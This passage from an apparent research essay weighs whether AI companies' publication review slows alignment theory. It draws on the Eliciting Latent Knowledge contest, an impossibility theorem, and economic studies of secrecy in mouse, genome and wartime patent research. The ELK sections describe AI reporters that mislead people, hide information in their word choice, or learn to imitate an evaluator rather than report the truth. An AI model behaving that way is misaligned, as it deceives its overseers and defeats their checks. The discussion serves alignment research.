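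Several entrants, for example, suggested rewarding the reporter if its answers helped another AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because an honest account of the vault should be more useful to that system than an account of what a human would believe. The organisers answered that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words while still misleading people. Entrants then proposed to prevent this by restricting the possible answers or requiring them to be consistent. The organisers needed a harder counterexample, in which the reporter passes on the information through details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. They awarded prizes to the proposals that forced them to add this assumption.

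Other entrants proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers across a series of similar cases. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might raise the screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would report the diamond missing until the screen moved too fast to see, and would then suddenly report it safe. A direct translator would describe successive thefts in much the same way. The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but a large change to its meaning.

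The discussion also helped correct a mistake by the organisers. After the results came out, an entrant complained that they had rejected a proposal because of a counterexample that did not apply to it. An organiser first defended the decision, then admitted to misremembering the proposal and perhaps misunderstanding it. After several long exchanges, the organiser agreed that one version of the idea looked more promising than the related proposals that hidden messages could defeat, and suggested a new counterexample that still needed work. A private reviewer could have made the same mistake, but the author would have had less chance of getting it corrected.

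Company researchers took part as well. Jacob Hilton, then still at OpenAI, won $10,000 for one first-round proposal and shared $5,000 for another. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind advised on a prize-winning entry that Varma and Kumar describe in *ELK contest submission*. At least in early 2022, researchers at both companies could contribute to an outside theoretical project. If they could still do so under the current rules, that would be good evidence that secrecy does little harm to early-stage theory, but there has been no comparable contest to test this.

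Openness did not produce a solution. In a comment on the results, Mark Xu, one of the report's authors, said the problem was evidently too hard for a simple trick to solve, and gave about a one in three chance that a full solution was possible. A reader thought it was a mistake to insist on a method that would work in the worst case, because this ruled out the most promising approaches. The group kept that aim and looked for better tools. According to the Alignment Research Center's website, it next published a paper on an open problem in formalising "the presumption of independence", which it considered central to its approach.

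Others could join that later work too. Christiano asked whether anyone who has the internal numbers of a neural network with a certain very unlikely property can always give a short, convincing proof that the network is not random. At Texas, Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out for which kinds of random network the question makes sense, since some kinds give nearly the same output whatever the input. They have not answered the question itself. Aaronson is sceptical of Christiano's conjecture that the answer is yes, and expects that such a property could hold for no reason anyone can understand.

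Experimenters also used the original report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models with hidden knowledge, on which researchers can test methods for extracting that knowledge. Its acknowledgements thank Samuel Marks, apparently the Sam Marks who won the largest prize in the first round.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues published a theorem more than four years after the report, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). The paper gives the example of an AI system that learns to judge whether code is correct from examples that a human engineer has labelled without mistakes. The system might learn to recognise correct code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies get a perfect score in training, but they give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

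They prove that this ambiguity is general. If developers choose between equally capable systems only by their behaviour in training, they may end up with one that imitates the evaluator. This can happen even if every evaluation was correct, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn to predict them, every system that performs best will imitate the evaluator.

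Two of the five authors, Tom Everitt and Jon Richens, also worked on *General agents contain world models*, which DeepMind's alignment team counts among its own results. The theorem confirms what the contest organisers suspected in 2022, when they told entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that a solution would require looking inside the model. Friedl and colleagues do not rule out methods that do this. They also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, whereas all the counterexamples in the contest depended on a mismatch between the two. They therefore prove that one class of methods fails even on an easier version of the problem, and they hope that others will relax the assumption.

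## What studies of secrecy in other sciences found

Suppose theorists need five rounds of exchange to turn a rough idea into a sound result. In each round, someone shares an argument and someone else finds a flaw in it. If each round takes three months, they finish in 15 months. If three of the five contributions come from a company that holds each one for six months, they finish in 33 months. If the company holds only the final paper for six months, the total is 21 months.

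These figures are illustrative, and nobody has reported that Google DeepMind applies its six-month embargo to theory in this way. The calculation also assumes that outsiders never find a missing step themselves and that nobody loses interest while waiting. Economists have studied what happened to later research in biology and engineering when an owner or a government restricted access to a result, and their findings help show how realistic those assumptions are.

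### When researchers are better left alone

Economists usually justify public funding of basic research by arguing that companies do too little of it because they can't keep all the profits. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) looked for a reason to have universities even if a company could own every idea. In their model, academics choose their own projects and methods, while a company's managers tell its researchers what to work on.

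A line of research, such as developing a drug from a biological discovery, has several stages. Each stage must succeed before the next can start, and nobody earns anything until the last one succeeds. At each stage, a researcher studies the previous result and then prefers one of two approaches. The practical approach completes the stage with probability p. The alternative interests the researcher more but does nothing for the project. The researcher prefers the practical approach with probability α, and neither the researcher nor the employer knows in advance which approach the researcher will prefer.

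Researchers who can choose their own approach accept a wage of R, which is what they could earn in another profession. They want an extra payment of z to work on the approach they like less. A researcher under a manager's control has to work on that approach with probability 1 − α, and so asks for R + (1 − α)z.

Let W be the value of completing the current stage. The employer can then compare the two arrangements:

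- Under control, the researcher always takes the practical approach, so the expected profit is pW − R − (1 − α)z.
- With freedom, the researcher takes it only a fraction α of the time, so the expected profit is αpW − R.
- Control is more profitable by (1 − α)pW − (1 − α)z.
- This difference is positive when pW is greater than z.

An employer should therefore control researchers only if the expected gain from a practical attempt is larger than the payment they would want for doing work they dislike. Early in a long project, this gain is small because the later stages may fail and will cost money either way. The gain grows with each success, so the employer should give researchers freedom at the start and take control near the end, and never benefits from switching back.

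Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if all ten stages succeed. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the last nine all succeed, completing the first is worth about $10 million. A company scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000. To finish the calculation, suppose that the practical approach has a 3% chance of success at each of the two stages below, and that researchers who are free to choose their approach pick it 80% of the time.

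| | First stage, controlled | First stage, free | Last stage, controlled | Last stage, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $300,000 | $240,000 | $300 million | $240 million |
| Wage | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected profit | $100,000 | $140,000 | $299.8 million | $239.9 million |

The wage matters at the first stage but hardly at all at the last. Much alignment theory resembles the first stage, because a new definition may be many steps from a usable training method, and most new definitions probably lead nowhere. A proof about an oversight method that a company plans to use next month is closer to the last stage.

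The case for freedom is stronger if the alternative approach sometimes starts a new line of research. A manager who forbids that approach also loses the chance of a new line, so the expected gain from the practical approach has to exceed z plus the expected value of any new line the researcher might have started. Aghion and colleagues conclude that a company will develop an idea more narrowly than academics would. They cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its core business, but acknowledge that this is not a sharp test of their theory.

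Aghion and colleagues mention that some companies allow partial freedom, such as 3M and Google, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. To explain this, they assume that managers must make an effort to understand a project before they can direct it. Managers have more reason to make that effort as the payoff gets closer, so researchers gradually lose their freedom. DeepMind's safety team has similarly moved from conceptual work towards practical problems with Gemini, though Shah and Farquhar gave other reasons for that change. Companies also can't commit in advance to leaving researchers alone, as universities can by giving them tenure.

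The model is about who chooses a project, but a company could let a theorist work on anything and still refuse to release the result. The model therefore applies to publication review only to the extent that researchers choose their projects with a reviewer in mind, as the former OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer said they did.

Researchers give up money for freedom in their work. The economist Scott Stern studied new biology PhDs who had received several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person, which avoids the problem that the most able scientists may get both more money and more freedom. According to Aghion and colleagues, Stern found that pay was roughly 20–30% lower in jobs that let scientists pursue their own research or encouraged them to publish. They suspect that this understates how much scientists value freedom, because the comparison leaves out those who would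 refuse company work at any salary.

If AI researchers have similar preferences, a company that restricts publication must pay perhaps a quarter more to hire the same person. The extra pay is small for a company that spends billions on computing power, so it is unlikely to make the company relax its rules. The company would lose more by missing out on researchers who would not join at any salary.

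### Engineered mice

It is hard to measure the effect of restrictions by comparing restricted results with open ones, because owners tend to restrict the results they expect to be valuable. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which access changes for reasons unrelated to how valuable a result is expected to be.

The chemical company DuPont held patents on methods for engineering laboratory mice, including a way to switch off a gene in chosen tissues and a way to breed mice prone to cancer. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, signed agreements with DuPont that greatly reduced what researchers had to pay to use these methods, according to an American Economic Association summary of the research.

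*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked individual mice to the papers that described them, then compared how later research changed for mice covered by the agreements and for mice outside them. If interest in all mice was rising, research on the mice outside the agreements would rise too.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) summarizes an early version of the study, which found that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20–40% relative to the others. Murray and colleagues found that the increase came from a wider variety of research paths, as expected under the model of academic freedom. Researchers who were new to the mice also entered the field, much as newcomers brought fresh ideas to the Alignment Research Center's contest. Scientists did not create fewer engineered mice after access became cheaper, which is evidence against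 the fear that openness removes the incentive to make them. But the agreements applied to academics, who had other reasons to continue, so this finding is weak evidence about what a company would do.

### Human genes

The public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, raced to sequence human DNA. Celera released a draft in 2001 and then stopped, while the public project continued until 2003. In between, Celera controlled 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known, that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to develop a product from a gene had to negotiate a licence.

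Williams compared Celera's genes with others first sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on the links between each Celera gene and a disease or other trait, and 2.1 for each of the other genes. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap existed because the public project had deliberately started with genes known to matter in medicine, so the ones left for Celera were less promising on average. To account for this, Williams followed each gene over time and found that research on it increased in the year it became public and stayed at the higher level. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists had shown about equal interest in both groups before 2001, so the comparison should show the effect of one more year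 of restriction.

The two groups of genes soon had similar numbers of publications each year, but scientists continued to know less about the genes released later. Williams could not rule out that each extra year of restriction permanently set knowledge back by a full year. Across all the comparisons, Celera's control seems to have reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for early access to data that they knew would be free within about two years. Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said that they "didn't want to wait for it."

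A US policy had let laboratories wait up to six months before releasing their DNA sequences, a delay much like DeepMind's embargo. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the heads of the public project's largest laboratories agreed instead to post data within 24 hours, partly to encourage further research. Nobody measured the effect of the six-month wait, so the change is evidence only of expert opinion. DNA sequences also differ from theoretical work, because a sequence is ready to use once a machine has read it reliably, while a theorist may need weeks to decide whether an argument is worth anyone's time.

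*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), by Williams and the economist Bhaven Sampat, complicates the lesson from Celera. They used successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to study how gene patents affected later research and investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before the patent. After allowing for this in two different ways, they found that the patents had no quantitatively important effect.

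Ownership alone therefore doesn't always discourage other researchers. Patents may discourage them less than Celera's restrictions did because a patent holder must publish the invention, whereas Celera controlled the data itself and prohibited its redistribution. If this explains the difference, publication review should do more harm than patents, because outsiders can't read an unpublished proof. But outsiders could also view Celera's data, so the difficulty of negotiating with the company may have mattered more than any lack of information.

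### Secret patents in the Second World War

The closest historical parallel to blocking a paper is an order to keep an invention secret. In July 1940 the US Congress let the patent office issue such orders when publication might harm national defence. Officials sealed more than 11,000 patent applications on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed a sealed invention risked two years in prison.

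Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the effects of the secrecy orders on patents. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so those patents would probably have attracted more attention than others anyway. To account for this, Gross used the government's cancellation of nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. By then, an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for less than a year. Gross compared each group with ordinary patents of the same year and technical class. On average, secrecy delayed the patents on inventions from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years.

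Longer secrecy reduced later use of an invention, at least for firms that had no contract with the main wartime research agency. With ordinary patents as the comparison group, these firms' sealed patents from 1945, which were secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940. Firms cited their own sealed patents as often as usual, so the reduction was in use by outsiders. Managers at an AI company might likewise see their own researchers building on an unpublished result and not notice what others would have done with it.

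Gross found no such effect for the agency's contractors, possibly because they could ask for permission to discuss a sealed invention with trusted manufacturers and military suppliers. If so, limited sharing could preserve some of the benefits of openness. But the contractors also had the government as a customer. And wartime engineers knew which suppliers they needed to talk to, while a theorist often doesn't know who will find the flaw in a proof.

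The gap in citations was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original and faded in later ones. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work. Secrecy of this kind slows a field for a few years but does not permanently close off a line of research.

Firms with a larger share of their applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts reacted most. Gross could not be sure whether the firms had stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. The first is more likely, because large firms find it easier to protect inventions without patents. If firms had only stopped applying, large ones should have reacted more strongly than small ones.

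This is the best evidence from another field that secrecy can reshape research as well as delay it. However, firms could not earn money from a sealed invention, and that probably influenced them more than frustration about publishing. A theorist at an AI company still draws a salary when a reviewer blocks a paper. The loss is mainly to the theorist's reputation, which matters to people who may want to return to a university, and some researchers have left companies over it.

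The orders also kept the sealed inventions from becoming widely known, as the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of sealed patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. For inventions that could help an enemy, this secrecy might have justified losing a few years of research. Publishing most alignment theory poses no comparable danger, so a company has less reason to accept such a loss.

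Gross's account of the procedure may apply to companies too. Four agencies reviewed the patent applications, and any one could have an invention kept secret. All four had to agree to lift an order early, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. A company that requires several approvals for each paper creates the same imbalance, because one nervous reviewer can stop a paper that everyone else considers harmless.

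### Whether companies would pay for theory without secrecy

Defenders of publication review could reply that companies fund research to gain an advantage. If rivals could read everything immediately, a company might fund less research, and outsiders would have full access to a smaller body of work. The traditional economic argument for public funding of research starts from the same premise.

Aghion and colleagues discuss a model by Hellmann and Perotti in which the open exchange of ideas in academia gives an early idea the best chance of completion, because the person who can finish it is more likely to hear about it. Open exchange also makes the idea easier to steal. A company protects its early ideas by controlling who hears them, so some people who might have completed them never hear about them.

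Celera's history gives the reply some support. In 1998, after Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its planned completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If Celera entered the race because it expected to sell exclusive access, the prospect of secrecy may have helped scientists get the whole genome sooner, even though research on Celera's genes suffered. Williams does not estimate the overall effect.

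The reply is weaker for alignment theory. Publishing a better way to improve chatbots helps a company's competitors take its customers, but publishing a proof that some oversight scheme fails may help them avoid a dangerous mistake, which benefits the company too. Companies that fund this work for safety or for their reputation have little reason to stop when rivals read it. The reply is stronger for theory that leads to a useful training method, which a rival could copy without paying for the years of failed attempts.

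Paying a company to publish can also replace the reward it gets from secrecy. Williams suggests that a government or another buyer could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its genes immediately. A funder could similarly pay a company for theoretical results on condition that it publishes them. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project has a similar effect, except that the company is the funder and is paying for theory it will not control.

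### How far the findings apply to alignment theory

The mice and the genes were inputs that other scientists could not easily make themselves. Theorists need little beyond time and knowledge of the field, so an outsider can often rediscover a withheld idea, as the overlap between entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest suggests. In the example of the 33-month project, outsiders who took three months to work out one of the withheld steps would finish in 30 months. Rediscovery therefore limits the damage, but it duplicates work.

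Unpublished experiments, such as DeepMind's with trained debaters, are harder to replace, and withholding them is more like withholding a lab mouse from other researchers. Withholding failed ideas is also a problem, because researchers who don't know an approach has failed may spend months on it.

Alignment theory also has few experts, and many of them work at a handful of companies. When Celera's terms discouraged one laboratory from studying a gene, hundreds of others could have studied it instead. But if the three people most likely to spot an error in an alignment paper all work at one company and can't comment on outside drafts, there may be nobody to take their place.

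Errors are also harder to detect in alignment theory. Even in secret, doctors can check whether a gene predicts a disease and engineers can check whether a radar set works, but alignment theorists seldom have such a test. The economists counted papers, citations, patents and diagnostic tests, so their estimates leave out mistakes that survived because too few people saw the work. Such mistakes could be the greatest harm secrecy does to alignment theory.

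The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. The restrictions that Williams and Gross studied also lasted much longer than six months. If a year of restriction delays knowledge by a year, as Williams's results allow, one six-month embargo on a finished theorem delays it by about six months. A longer delay, like the one in the 33-month example, would occur only if the company also held back the unfinished exchanges.
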